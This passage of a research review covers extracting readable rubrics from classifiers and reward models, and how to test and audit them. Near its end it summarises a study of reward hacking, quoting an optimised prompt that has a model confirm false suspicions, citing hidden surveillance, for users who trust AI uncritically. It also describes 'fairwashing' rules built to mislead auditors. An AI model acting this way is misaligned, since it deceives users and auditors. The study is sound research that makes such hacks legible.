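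The gain also depended on the model. With Amazon Nova Lite, five of the six methods scored below the starting prompt on HelpSteer2. Across all four tasks, 14 of the 24 scores were below the starting prompt's score and three were equal to it.

These searches had only 20 training questions, far fewer than someone copying a classifier would use, so the study is limited evidence about larger searches. Researchers replying to it have nonetheless mostly accepted the finding and asked when optimisation does help. Cui and colleagues report that DSPy found nothing better than its default instruction in 35% of their runs. DSPy also scored candidates on batches of 35 cases, where scores were up to 14 points higher than on the test set. Their method, ERGO, beat its starting prompt in 61% of runs, and most of its average gain came from the two datasets where the starting prompt did very badly.

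In the other reply, *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) dispute that the failures are random. They analysed almost 20,000 edits by three optimisers on reasoning tasks. On tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, edits that added redundant text were associated with a loss of 6.0 points, and edits that told the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with a gain of 6.2. Only these two of 60 associations survived a correction for multiple testing. The optimisers also chose the edits, often in response to earlier failures, so the edits may not have caused the changes. This is fairly weak evidence that one could predict which edits will work.

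None of these studies used a classifier's decisions as labels. A classifier with a strange convention probably leaves more room for improvement than a reasoning task, because no judge would guess the convention without being told. But the format effect could easily be mistaken for success. If a search makes the judge write a score for each answer before choosing, agreement with a reward model may rise even though the rubric contains no new information about that model. A fairer baseline gives the judge the same format instructions without the criteria.

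### Agreement by class and by group

A change in wording often makes a judge flag more or fewer cases without making it better at telling them apart. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wrote eight alternatives by hand to a prompt for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Some were much simpler, and others included instructions meant to correct specific mistakes. None beat the original on both false alarms and missed attacks. When they plotted one error rate against the other, the nine prompts lay roughly on a straight line for each model, so fewer misses meant more false alarms.

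The experiment used existing labels for attacks and harmless requests. It did not include an automatic search, and the original prompt may already have been good, so a search that starts from a poor prompt could do better. The text calls the data test sets, but the chart's caption calls them training sets. If some of the corrected mistakes came from the same data, the new prompts had an advantage and still did not outperform the original.

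Kim and colleagues found similar shifts. With a terser prompt, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 21.2% of genuine references, down from 58.0%, but it also caught fewer of the invented ones, 72.0% instead of 91.4%.

Someone copying a classifier should therefore report agreement separately for the cases the classifier flags and the cases it doesn't. If one rate rises and the other falls, the new rubric may only have changed how strict the judge is. Marchenko and Somov (2026) use a good control for this in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*. They made eleven copies of their starting prompt, each with a different one-line rule for unsure cases. A rubric is better at telling cases apart only if it catches more than these copies do at the same false-alarm rate.

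#### The worst-off group

A rubric can also agree with the classifier on most comments but fail on a particular group, such as comments in African-American English. Marchenko and Somov show that the natural figure to report, agreement in the group where it is lowest, is unreliable. Their first task was to detect toxicity in comments from CivilComments that mention one of eight identities, using human labels. The judge was Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. They compared 36 prompts with the starting prompt: 25 from optimisers such as GEPA and ProTeGi, and the eleven one-line edits.

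The best of the 36 raised balanced accuracy in the worst group by 0.019. Chance alone would have given the best of 36 a gain of 0.027 on average.

They estimated the chance figure from verdicts they already had. They drew 4,000 random resamples of the test comments and computed every prompt's gain in each one. They then subtracted each prompt's actual gain, so that no prompt had a real advantage, and recorded the largest remaining gain in each resample. The average of those 4,000 numbers is the gain the best prompt would be expected to show by chance. The calculation needs no new judge calls, so there is little reason to omit it when reporting the best of many rubrics.

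Of the 36 prompts, 31 significantly raised or lowered the judge's accuracy on the class it handled worse. But none significantly improved balanced accuracy over the whole test, so the prompts mostly changed how strict the judge was, as in the Gemini experiment.

The worst-group figure can also hide a real improvement. On a second task, which used toxic comments in six languages, one of GEPA's prompts raised balanced accuracy for Amharic, the worst language, by 6.1 points. It also beat the one-line edits at a similar rate of false alarms. German then became the worst language, so the worst-group figure rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant. On a third task, which involved contradictions between sentences, the best gain was 3.8 points, well above the 1.4 expected by chance.

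Splitting the test into groups also makes each figure noisier. On the third task, 17 of 22 optimised prompts were significantly better than the starting prompt over the whole test, but none was significantly better when Marchenko and Somov divided the same cases into ten random groups and looked at the lowest group score.

For a copied classifier, it is best to name a few groups before looking at any results and to report the results for every group. Because the classifier supplies the labels, researchers can also collect 1,000 comments in each group instead of relying on the 40 in a random sample.

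Four of the optimised prompts produced significant gains in the group that started worst. When Marchenko and Somov gave them to two other judges, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, none of the gains held and three of the eight results were significant losses. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) likewise found that the benefit of GEPA's prompts for science and algebra questions didn't reliably carry over to other models. A held-out figure for a rubric should therefore come with the name of the judge used.

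### New kinds of input

Held-out cases usually come from the same pool as the cases used in the search, so they can't show whether the rubric matches the classifier on other kinds of text. Kramár and colleagues deliberately made all their test sets differ from their training and validation data. For ordinary requests, they trained on traffic from one Google product and tested on traffic from another. They also tested on long prompts, conversations that become harmful over several turns, and disguised attacks.

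Their results include a classifier and a judge that give completely different results. The classifier is a linear probe on Gemini's internal activations, and the judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt.

| | Attacks the probe missed | Attacks the judge missed | Agreement of probe and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | At least 77% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 6.1% | At most 7% |

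The last column follows from the other two. On short attacks, the probe and the judge can disagree only where one of them missed the attack. On long attacks, they disagreed nearly every time, because the probe missed nearly all of them and the judge caught nearly all of them. Nobody had tuned this judge to match the probe, but a rubric learned from short prompts could also disagree with the probe on long ones, and testing it on held-out short prompts would not reveal this.

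Similarly, if most comments in the search are short, the rubric won't include Perspective's 501-character limit. The judge will then flag an insult in the last line of a long comment, even though Perspective did not process that line.

The classifier and the judge can also disagree if they were trained in different years. In Kim and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of genuine references from 2021–2023 and 75.9% of those from 2024–2025, most likely because it didn't recognise papers published after its training. Comments with new slang are therefore worth testing separately.

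The best inputs to test first are those the rubric's users expect to meet, such as longer texts or texts from other websites, other languages or later months. If agreement falls sharply on one of these, one can add such cases to the search or state that the rubric doesn't apply to them.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

A rubric can pass all these tests and still rely on the wrong feature. To catch this, one changes a single feature of a comment and checks whether the classifier's score and the judge's probability shift by similar amounts. This shows whether the classifier behaves as a criterion describes, whereas deleting the criterion shows only whether the judge follows it.

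A language model can write the altered versions, though a person should check a sample. It is hard to change only one thing, since a comment rewritten in another dialect may also come out ruder or shorter. The results for 100 comments per feature might look like this invented example:

| Change to the comment | Average shift in classifier's score | Average shift in judge's probability |
|---|---|---|
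| "Tall" becomes "gay" | +0.45 | +0.41 |
| Same content in African-American English | +0.18 | +0.01 |
| Blunt tone becomes polite | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| Three neutral sentences added | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| Reworded, with nothing else changed | +0.01 | −0.02 |

This rubric reproduces the classifier's reaction to the word "gay", but not its reaction to dialect or the way extra text weakens an insult's effect on the score. Tone also affects the rubric's scores far more than the classifier's. The last row is a control that shows how much any rewording changes the two scores.

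The average shifts can match by accident. If the classifier's score rises only on half the comments and the judge's probability rises only on the other half, both averages may be +0.20 even though the two never rise together. One should therefore also compare the shifts pair by pair.

Kim and colleagues ran a simpler test of this type, with one model at a time and no classifier to match. They removed one field from each reference and measured how often the model labelled genuine references as invented. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 14.5% with all the fields, 50.0% without the title, and 14.5% without the digital identifier. The model's verdicts evidently depended much more on the title than on the identifier.

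### Different rubrics with equal agreement

High agreement between a rubric and a classifier doesn't show which features the classifier uses, because features often occur together. Suppose a reward model mostly favours longer answers, and longer answers are nearly always more detailed. Two searches could then return different rubrics, "prefer the longer answer" and "prefer the more detailed answer", that both agree closely with the model.

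| Pairs of answers | Number | "Longer" agrees | "More detailed" agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longer answer is more detailed | 485 | 415 | 415 |
| The longer answer is less detailed | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| All held-out pairs | 500 | 425 (85%) | 420 (84%) |
| New pairs, with the longer answer padded and less detailed | 200 | 140 (70%) | 60 (30%) |

The rubrics differ on only 15 of the 500 held-out pairs, and a gap of five cases could easily be luck. A larger random sample would be an inefficient way to tell them apart, since the rubrics would agree on about 97% of it. The 200 new pairs are enough to distinguish them. They also show that length doesn't fully explain the reward model's choices, because it picked the shorter answer in 60 of them.

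In Cui and colleagues' experiments on human labels, the prompt optimisation methods ERGO and GEPA had almost the same average accuracy. Yet there were 113 test cases that ERGO usually got right and GEPA usually got wrong, and another 84 where the reverse was true. In the hate speech task, ERGO's rule that profanity alone isn't hate speech led the judge to miss slurs against women, which GEPA's broader definition caught. Readers of the two prompts would get different ideas of what counted as hate speech in that dataset.

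The main remedy is to run the search several times from different starting texts and see what recurs. The starting text can strongly affect the result. In *Reflection in the Dark* (2026), GEPA started from a defective prompt for school maths and lowered its accuracy from 23.81% to 13.50%. A method that includes random restarts reached 87.57% from the same prompt, though it also differed from GEPA in other ways. For a rubric meant to copy Perspective, one run could start from a single line, another from Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity, and a third from a list of unusual features. Changing the training cases and the optimiser model in some runs makes the comparison stronger.

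To compare the finished rubrics, it is better to have the judge apply each criterion alone to the same few hundred comments, and to treat two criteria as the same if they pick out mostly the same comments. Comparing the wording isn't enough, because "flag condescension" and "flag comments that talk down to others" are the same criterion, and two runs may use "hostile" for quite different comments.

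A criterion that recurs in all five runs may still not describe the classifier. If the runs used the same optimiser model, they share its tendency to propose sensible criteria, and "detailed" may appear every time because no run proposed "long". A criterion found in only one run may also be a real quirk of the classifier that the other runs missed. The altered pairs can test whether the classifier follows either kind of criterion. The most useful new cases are those on which two good rubrics give opposite verdicts, because the classifier's verdict then counts against one of them.

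### What the rubric leaves unexplained

Some disagreement will remain after all this, and part of it may be impossible to remove while keeping the rubric readable. Suppose a classifier adds up 30 independent cues, such as particular word endings, punctuation and sentence lengths. Each cue occurs in half of the comments and shifts the log-odds (the total before σ turns it into a probability) by 0.2 towards flagging or away from it. One cue alone moves the probability only from 50% to 55%, but if 20 cues point towards flagging and ten away from it, the total is 2 and the probability is 88%.

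A judge given one cue would match this classifier on about 57% of comments, and a judge given eight would match it on about two-thirds. A rubric with all 30 cues would be tedious to read, and a language model is unlikely to add them up accurately. The search would also tend to drop each cue, because a single cue hardly improves agreement. This may be one reason eXTC's rulebooks scored below a fine-tuned classifier.

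One can check for weak cues by training a small model, such as a logistic regression on word counts, to predict which cases the rubric gets wrong and in which direction. If it predicts these errors well above chance on new cases, the classifier's decisions contain a pattern that the rubric lacks. A few words with large weights suggest a missing criterion that could still be written down, while hundreds of small weights suggest cues that are hard to put into words. If the model can't predict the errors, they may be noise or follow a pattern too complex for it.

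The remaining disagreements belong next to the rubric, sorted by what is known about them. For a rubric that matches the classifier on 880 of 1,000 held-out comments, the account might look like this, with each disagreement counted in the first row that fits:

| Disagreements | Number |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict changes on reruns | 45 |
| The classifier's score is very close to the threshold | 30 |
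| A missing criterion, confirmed on new cases | 15 |
| No explanation | 30 |

Readers also need to know how many of the 30 unexplained comments the classifier flagged and the judge allowed, and how many the judge flagged and the classifier allowed. Printing a random sample of them in full helps. A comment that the classifier scored at 0.98 and the judge confidently allowed deserves more attention than a dozen borderline ones.

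An explanation should move a comment out of the last row only after it has correctly predicted the classifier's decisions on comments that nobody had looked at when they thought of it. It is easy to read the 30 comments and think of a reason for each, but those reasons may be wrong. Marchenko and Somov had worked with their measurements for a long time when they wrote down 18 predictions for follow-up experiments, and only five held up fully.

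## What people can find by reading the rubric

In all the tests of agreement, the judge reads the rubric, but the reason for writing a rubric is that people can read it too. People who call a rubric readable may mean that they understand its sentences, that they could use it to predict the classifier's decision on a new comment, or that they would notice a criterion that shouldn't be there.

A reader can understand a rubric without being able to predict the classifier's decisions. Anyone understands "flag hostile comments", but two readers could easily disagree about whether Perspective would flag "The mayor lies every time she opens her mouth". A reader can also predict every decision correctly, including the one on "I am a gay man", without ever asking whether the line about sexual orientation belongs in the rubric.

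### Testing each ability with people

An informative way to test understanding is to have several people apply one criterion to the same 30 comments and count how often they agree. The usual test asks people to rate how easy the text was to follow, from 1 to 5. That test is easy to run but less informative, because it measures how well people think they understand.

*Simulatability* is a person's ability to predict a model's decisions from an explanation. In *ReShap* (2026), for example, 50 people looked at scenes from Ms. Pac-Man and a decision tree that stood in for a trained game-playing program, and had to work out which move the tree would choose. Their answers were checked against the tree's move, not the original program's. The same design applied to a rubric would measure agreement with the judge. Testing whether a rubric helps people predict Perspective requires comparing their predictions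 with Perspective's own scores. It also requires a control group without the rubric, because most people can guess that Perspective flags a string of slurs.

Experiments with people are slow, so recent studies often have a language model make the predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanation, in which case a correct prediction doesn't show that the explanation helped. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used GPT-5-mini and found that explanations rewritten as fluent prose improved its predictions only slightly.

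Auditors most need to notice bad criteria, but this ability is the hardest to test, because asking "is anything wrong with line 4?" gives the answer away. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that explanation methods often help people identify a misleading feature they already suspect, but work poorly for unexpected ones. Written criteria may work better, since a reader can notice a strange line without looking for it.

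Showing people how a model works can also make them worse at spotting its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with help from a simple formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but the formula used either two features or eight, and only some people saw its weights. People who saw the weights of the two-feature formula were best at predicting its output. But in the first experiment, people who saw the weights were less likely to correct the formula's large errors on apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

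Two changes seemed to help. When people made their own estimate before seeing the model, those who saw the weights corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out the unusual apartments, the difference between the groups nearly disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra detail had overloaded people. The participants were correcting wrong predictions rather than looking for criteria that didn't belong in the formula, but both changes are easy to copy when reading a rubric.

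Rubrics extracted from trained classifiers have hardly been tested with human readers. Sodhi et al. interpreted ARGO's rubrics themselves. He et al. evaluated their explanations of reward models in three ways, none of which involved human readers. There appears to be no published experiment in which people read such a rubric and then tried to predict the classifier's decisions or find an unwanted criterion.

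Researchers could run this experiment by planting a fault. They would train one toxicity classifier on ordinary labels and another on labels that count every mention of a sexual orientation as toxic, then extract a rubric from each. Each reader would get one of the two rubrics and list anything objectionable, without being told what to look for. The difference between the two groups in how many people object to a line about sexual orientation would measure how well people can find the fault by reading the rubric. A third group would see only 50 of the faulty classifier's decisions, to test whether people find the fault more often from a rubric than from examples.

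### Promptimizer: steering one's own rubric

*Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) studies people reading and steering an optimised rubric. The tool helps someone build a personal filter for online comments, so the labels are the user's own and there is no existing classifier to copy.

Each rubric has an overall description, positive criteria for what to catch, negative criteria for what to let through, and four labelled examples. The judge reads comments in batches of five. It judges each batch five times, in shuffled order, and the majority verdict on each comment counts. If the five verdicts on a comment differ, the rubric may be ambiguous about it, so Promptimizer asks the user to label these comments first.

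To repair mistakes, a language model writes down a likely reason for each one, and the tool groups similar reasons. The model then proposes edits that each add or change a positive or negative criterion. Users can pick a single mistake and correct the model's guess about why they disagree, pick a common pattern of mistakes, or rewrite the description themselves. When the model proposes several edits, users choose one.

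In the experiment, 16 people, mostly graduate students, each labelled 200 comments about either political hate speech or food culture. They refined a filter three times with Promptimizer, while ProTeGi refined the same starting filter automatically for three rounds. On 100 test comments, the filters were about equally accurate, at 63.8% for Promptimizer and 63.0% for ProTeGi, but participants rated Promptimizer's filters as better and easier to understand. All 16 preferred Promptimizer, although they found it fairly demanding to use.

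Participants' ratings of their filters were a poor guide to the filters' measured accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have fixed the mistakes they cared about most, but can't rule out that a few memorable comments, or the participants' own effort, influenced the ratings.

The ratings for ease of understanding have a similar problem, because people who had chosen each edit knew why it was there. Participants praised the separate lists, and one complained about the "huge block of text" from ProTeGi. But before the refinement, when participants had labelled examples but not yet chosen any edits, they found the two kinds of prompt about equally easy to understand. Wang and colleagues think this was because the prompts were still short. It could also mean that taking part in the edits mattered more than the layout, in which case an auditor who receives a finished rubric would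 get less of the benefit.

Ten YouTube creators then used the method for three weeks in a tool called Puffin. They built 41 filters, some to catch spam and hate speech and others to find video ideas or questions that deserved an answer. They generally found the filters understandable, though one found some descriptions too long and another suggested visual aids for the "and", "or" and "not" conditions. Labelling the ambiguous comments made one creator realise that his preferences weren't clear.

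Filters did badly when the decision depended on something outside the comment. One creator's filter for personal attacks caught insults two viewers were exchanging, because it couldn't distinguish them from insults aimed at her. The field study had no comparison group, and its only evidence on accuracy is the creators' impressions. The creators were also comparing the text with preferences they already had, which is easier than working out the preferences of an unfamiliar model.

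### iPOE: recording where each line came from

In *iPOE*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2026) try to make a rubric easier to understand by letting readers trace how it was made. A person or a language model explains why a training case has its label, and a language model turns that explanation into a guideline. This produces a large pool of guidelines.

The search starts with no guidelines and runs for up to 500 rounds. In each round, it draws a few guidelines from the pool and tries five operations: adding them, swapping them for existing ones, merging them with existing ones for the same label, deleting some existing ones, and shuffling the order. It keeps a change only if macro-F1 on the training data rises.

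Li and colleagues tested three small models on four sets of human labels, covering emotions, health claims and hate speech. Across all of these, macro-F1 on test cases averaged 0.46 with a plain instruction and 0.62 with the guidelines. The scores were almost the same whether people or a model had written the explanations. This helps when copying a classifier such as Perspective, which doesn't explain its scores. But a language model's explanation of a Perspective score is a guess, so anyone tracing a guideline back to its source would find only that guess.

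In one published history, for claims about Covid-19, the search built up a long rule over several merges for when evidence supports a claim. In round 43, it replaced the whole rule with one about face masks, which remained the only guideline until round 316. The history shows when the general rule disappeared, but not what errors it had led to. Three of the ten recorded edits left the text unchanged, even though the method is supposed to keep only edits that raise the score.

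Some of the 12 guidelines in the finished prompt for hate speech are strange. One lists "immigrants" as an inflammatory label and asks the judge to look for unusual apostrophes. A moderator would probably object to both on a first reading, so reading the rubric can reveal criteria that don't belong.

The same prompt is much less useful for predicting a decision. One guideline classes ethnic slurs as hate speech, a second classes them as offensive, and a third classes an insulting term as normal if the writer is being ironic. Each is clear on its own, but a reader can't tell which label the judge will choose for a slur.

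Li and colleagues call their prompts understandable but acknowledge that they ran no study with people, mainly because of the cost. *iPrOp*, an earlier system by Li and Klinger (2024), lets a person choose between versions of a prompt, but in its evaluation a program chose the version with the better score.

### When a plausible rubric earns too much trust

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether an explanation could make people trust a classifier they would otherwise reject. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model for bail decisions should and shouldn't use. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted past jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that used race and gender but ignored past jail terms and missed court dates. The classifier was a readable set of rules, so they could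 show it to some participants directly.

Forty-one students each saw either the classifier or one of three explanations, and decided whether they trusted the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the classifier | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules, with race and gender | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
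| An explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, but the differences are very large, even though the instructions warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The misleading explanations could agree with the classifier because other facts about a defendant were closely correlated with race and gender. Another six students could explore explanations for particular races or genders, and only one of them trusted the classifier. This suggests that auditors should be able to query the classifier as well as read a finished text, though six people is a very small sample.

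Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, describe how a company could mislead an auditor on purpose. They define fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. Their algorithm, LaundryML, looks for a short list of rules that minimises

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

where disagreement is the share of cases on which the rules and the model differ, and unfairness is the gap between two groups in how often they get a given decision. A higher β favours rules that look fairer, and λ penalises long lists. For a model that predicted income, the gap between men and women was 13 percentage points. LaundryML found rules with a gap of 5.8 points that still agreed with the model on 90.8% of cases.

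Later experiments in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that such rules agreed with the model about as well on people outside the group they were built for, and even with other models. A held-out agreement score therefore wouldn't expose the deception. An auditor who can query the classifier would do better to compare how often the classifier and the judge flag comments about each group. In the income example, the model's gap between groups was more than twice that of the rules.

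A search for a rubric can unintentionally produce a misleading result, because the optimiser model may favour sensible criteria and quite different rubrics can agree with the classifier about equally well. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues measure the risk of fairwashing by calculating the range of unfairness among explanations that agree well with the model. Researchers could do the same for rubrics by keeping every rubric whose agreement with the classifier is close to the best one's, and publishing the least flattering of them too.

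A list of criteria can also look sensible without showing whether each one counts for or against an answer. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted weights for a written rubric to preferences from the language model Gemma, guided by Claude's constitution. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. Someone who read the constitution and the criteria without the weights would probably assume it was negative.

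The paper's remedy is to forbid positive weights on undesirable behaviour. That is reasonable when building a new reward model, but in a rubric meant to describe an existing one, the rule would hide any undesirable behaviour the model rewards, which an auditor needs to find.

### A reading procedure for an auditor

Before reading the rubric, the auditor should label about 30 comments and write down the criteria they expect to find. The apartment experiments suggest that people notice errors more easily if they form an opinion first. People also find it hard to reconstruct what they expected once they have read a plausible text.

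The auditor can then look for criteria that reward style over substance by asking how a careless writer would satisfy each line. Criteria that reward headings, length or a confident tone are obvious candidates. "Gives concrete details" may be another, as with the ARGO rubric that rewarded concrete answers despite minor inaccuracies.

Criteria that reward an answer for including something deserve particular attention, since a writer can often satisfy them by adding text. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something and 8.6% for avoiding something. Training on these rubrics coincided with longer answers and more incorrect claims. The rubrics weren't copies of a classifier, though. In a copy, the same imbalance might accurately describe the reward model.

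Readers can also find vague words, whose meaning the judge has to supply. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a human audit of 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts on individual criteria. Weighted agreement was 90.9%, and most disagreements involved qualities like completeness, specificity and clarity. To test a line such as "flag disrespectful comments", an auditor can apply it to 20 comments and compare the results with the judge's verdicts on that line alone. If the auditor and the judge often differ, "disrespectful" needs a definition before anyone relies on the line.

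Some criteria never decide a case. *CDRRM* (2026) reports that most examples in existing rubric data sets have at least seven criteria, and that generated criteria often overlap. A reader can suspect that every case would satisfy a certain criterion, or that two criteria would always give the same answer, but has to delete a criterion and rerun the judge to find out whether it matters. If a criterion about accuracy has no effect, it is worth removing because it could convince readers that accuracy affects the reward model's scores.

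Finally, the auditor should compare the rubric with the list of expected criteria. If Perspective's rubric doesn't mention threats, Perspective may still respond to them, because the rubric may omit threats only because the judge flags them by default. Judges can rely heavily on such defaults. In *C2* (2026), a judge based on Qwen3 was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric and 62.4% with one picked at random from those the model had written.

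To find out why the line is missing, the auditor can run the classifier and the judge, which gets no rubric, on 50 comments that contain threats and 50 similar ones that don't.

| Classifier flags the threats | Judge flags them without a rubric | Likely reason the line is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The judge does this by default |
| Yes | No | The search missed a criterion, or another line covers threats |
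| No | Yes | The search missed an exception, or another line already prevents the flag |
| No | No | The classifier doesn't react to threats |

If the judge flags threats by default, the version of the rubric for human readers should still include "flag threats", with a note that it came from this test, not the search. Readers need the line to predict what Perspective does, and a judge with different defaults may need it too.

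## Editing the rubric and putting it to use

An auditor who objects to a line in the rubric can change it and see how the judge's decisions change. A good edit changes the decisions the auditor wants changed and no others. The search counted the classifier's decisions as correct, and they still count as correct for cases the edit shouldn't affect. For the cases it should affect, people have to choose the correct verdicts themselves, preferably before they see the edited rubric's results.

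Agreement with the classifier should therefore fall. If somebody deletes the rubric's line about sexual orientation and the judge still flags "I am a gay man", as Perspective does, the edit has failed.

### Counting intended and unintended changes

ARGO's rubric for the ordinary users' reward model includes a preference for an "affirmative, confident tone". Sodhi and colleagues warn that a reward model can over-reward this style even when the content is somewhat speculative. In an example with invented numbers, an editor deletes the line and tests the result on 1,000 pairs of answers. In 200 pairs, the confident answer contains an error and the cautious one is correct. In another 200, the confident answer is correct and the other hedges for no reason. The remaining 600 are ordinary pairs with a similar tone. The editor runs the original rubric twice, as a control, and then runs the edited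 one.

| Pairs of answers | Number | Should the verdict change? | Changed on a rerun | Changed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answer is wrong, and the judge preferred it | 120 | Yes | 6 | 84 |
| Confident answer is wrong, and the judge rejected it | 80 | No | 4 | 4 |
| Confident answer is right, and the other hedges needlessly | 200 | No | 6 | 22 |
| Ordinary pairs | 600 | No | 24 | 30 |

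The edit changed 84 of the 120 verdicts it was supposed to change, or 70%. Verdicts on 56 of the other 880 pairs also changed, but a rerun alone would normally change 34. Most of the excess is in the third row. The deleted line had also rewarded justified confidence, and without it the judge more often picks answers that hedge needlessly. A better edit might replace the line with "ignore how confident an answer sounds, but mark down hedging about well-established facts". That version needs to be tested on fresh pairs, because the editor wrote it after seeing these results.

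The judge still picks the wrong answer in 36 pairs. Another line may be responsible, such as the one that rewards concrete content despite minor inaccuracies, or the judge may pick confident answers by default. Running the judge on these pairs without a rubric helps tell which. If it still picks the confident answers, deleting the line isn't enough, and the rubric needs an explicit instruction to ignore tone.

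The test set also has to be large enough to reveal damage. If no verdict changes among n cases, the true rate of unintended changes could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. With 36 cases, this upper bound is 8%, the limit Pu and colleagues set for newly spoiled decisions in RubricWorld. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 cases.

Damage can also build up over several edits. Pu and colleagues followed an essay-grading rubric through 100 rounds and counted the decisions that an edit had spoiled and no later edit had repaired. They point out that overall accuracy can recover while some of this damage remains. An editor should therefore compare each new version with both the original rubric and the previous version.

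#### Controls for wording

Rewording a line can change verdicts even when its meaning stays the same. Bagaria and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion, without the answer. The classifiers did better than chance, with some scores above 0.8. This may be partly because some criteria are harder to satisfy, but certain phrases may also push a judge towards a verdict. A useful control is to paraphrase the line without changing its meaning and count how many verdicts change.

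A judge may also give credit for a criterion regardless of what the answer contains. *MetaRubric* (2026) tested this on 1,000 answers by having GPT-5.5 delete everything an answer needed to satisfy a criterion and leave only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave 82.0% of the credit it had given before, and GPT-5.4-mini still gave 69.8%. Making a criterion stricter may have little effect with judges like these.

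Clearer wording doesn't guarantee that the judge does what people want. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without human labels made judges agree more with one another but not with people. If two judges give the same verdicts after an edit, the new line is probably clear, but it may still be wrong. Checking that requires comparing their verdicts with ones that people chose in advance. The paper also cites evidence that representative examples and added context tend to bring judges' verdicts closer to people's, while more complicated rubrics tend to move them further away.

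### Removing a hack from a prompt

*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) describes the most direct test of this kind of editing, though the test used instructions for answering questions rather than criteria for judging answers. Biddulph and Carroll study reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is calculated. Reinforcement learning stores such a trick in the model's weights, where nobody can read it. Biddulph and Carroll instead used GEPA to search for a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, that would earn a fixed model a high reward. They expected the trick to appear in the prompt in plain English.

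They built three settings, each with a deliberate flaw:

| Setting | Task | What the reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint at a wrong answer | Following the hint whenever there is one |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to users with mistaken or speculative ideas, using notes on how each user has treated past advice from AI | Agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically, but not with sceptical ones |
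| Word Chain | Link words through common phrases, such as *rock*, *roll* and *dice*, then criticise the result | Insisting that the chain is correct, because the grader also reads the criticism |

One optimised prompt for the sycophancy setting amounts to a decision procedure in which the model should first check the notes about the user. If the user consults professionals or checks facts, the model should attribute their suspicion to stress or coincidence. If the user acts on advice without review, it should confirm the suspicion and cite hidden surveillance or quantum technology.

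In all three settings, a significant majority of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hack. When models trained with reinforcement learning hacked about as often, they mentioned the hack less consistently in their chains of thought. In the sycophancy setting, they only sometimes wrote that they didn't believe the user's idea, and they very rarely mentioned how trusting the user was. Biddulph and Carroll chose settings where a model can hack without any reasoning. The contrast would probably be smaller for hacks that take planning, such as cheating on a programming task, because these hacks usually show up in the chain of thought.

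#### Pruning and editing the prompt

The sycophancy prompt also had rules about bold text, headings and greetings. Biddulph and Carroll developed an automatic method that removes the parts of a prompt that don't contribute to reward. The pruned prompt mostly contained the procedure for telling the two kinds of user apart and the reply for each. Pruning also suits a rubric, with agreement in place of reward, because it leaves an editor fewer lines to check.

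In a separate experiment, a language model deleted the instructions that described hacking, a step Biddulph and Carroll call *sanitisation*. With the edited prompts, the model generally hacked less and earned less of the flawed reward, while its true reward, which measures what the researchers wanted, went up. So the prompts also contained useful advice, and the deletions left it intact.

Biddulph and Carroll also show that sanitisation leaves little of the pruned sycophancy prompt except instructions to deny that there is scientific evidence, cite psychology or stress, and recommend something like therapy. That works in this setting because every user has a mistaken or speculative idea. A user with a justified complaint would probably get the same reply, and test cases from this setting couldn't reveal the problem. A fixed set of test cases for a rubric should therefore include some where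 the edited behaviour would be wrong.

#### Learning from a trained model

GEPA makes a few large changes to a prompt, whereas reinforcement learning makes many small changes to the weights. Reinforcement learning may therefore find strategies that GEPA misses. To narrow the gap, Biddulph and Carroll used reinforcement learning to train a "teacher" on the same task and gave GEPA examples of the teacher's answers. GEPA's prompts improved, even when GEPA didn't see the teacher's chain of thought.

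This part of the study is most similar to copying a classifier, because the optimiser model learns from a trained model's outputs without access to its reasons. But the teacher's full answers contain much more information than a classifier's scores, so the gain could be smaller for a rubric.

#### Where it failed

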